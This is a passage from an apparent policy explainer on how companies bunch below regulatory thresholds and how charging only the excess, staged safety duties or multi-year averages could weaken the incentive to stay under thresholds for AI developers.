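Not everyone responds to a notch. Pakistan's income tax used to apply a higher rate to a person's whole income once it crossed a threshold. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found sharp bunching just below the thresholds, but most taxpayers just above them who would have kept more money by earning less did not reduce their income. AI companies have tax advisers, so they probably respond more like carmakers than like Pakistani employees. But a start-up whose revenue is growing tenfold a year is unlikely to limit its sales to stay under $10 million. Bunching is more likely among slower-growing companies, and with readings that engineers can set exactly, such as the power capacity of a data centre or the number of operations in a training run.

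### Charging only the excess

A government can remove the jump by charging only on the amount above the threshold, as Britain does by exempting the first £25 million of British revenue from its digital services tax. At $10.1 million, the company in the example would owe 3% of $100,000, or $3,000. Each extra dollar of sales would earn it 17 cents after the levy instead of 20, so it would always gain by growing.

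The incentive to stop at the threshold becomes much weaker but doesn't disappear. The American income tax applies each higher rate only to income above the threshold for that rate. In a 2010 study of tax returns, Emmanuel Saez found that incomes bunched at the level where people first owed tax. Among the self-employed, they also bunched at one threshold of a tax credit for low earners. He found no bunching at the other thresholds he examined.

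Charging only the excess costs the government some revenue, because large companies get the exemption too. A company with $1 billion in revenue would owe $29.7 million instead of $30 million, a loss of 1%. The percentage loss is larger near the threshold, where a company with $20 million in revenue would owe $300,000 instead of $600,000. As with a progressive rate, the law would have to treat companies under common control as one.

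This solution is harder to apply to duties such as safety tests, which can't be scaled to the excess the way a 3% tax can. Lawmakers could instead introduce duties in stages, with a short report at a low threshold, an outside evaluation at a higher one and continuous monitoring above that. Developers would still have a reason to stop just below each threshold, but they would gain less by doing so than if all the duties began together. For a figure that varies from year to year, such as revenue, lawmakers could also use a three-year average, which a company can't lower much by moving a few invoices from December to January. An average would do little to stop developers from keeping training runs just below a threshold, since they choose the size of each run in advance.
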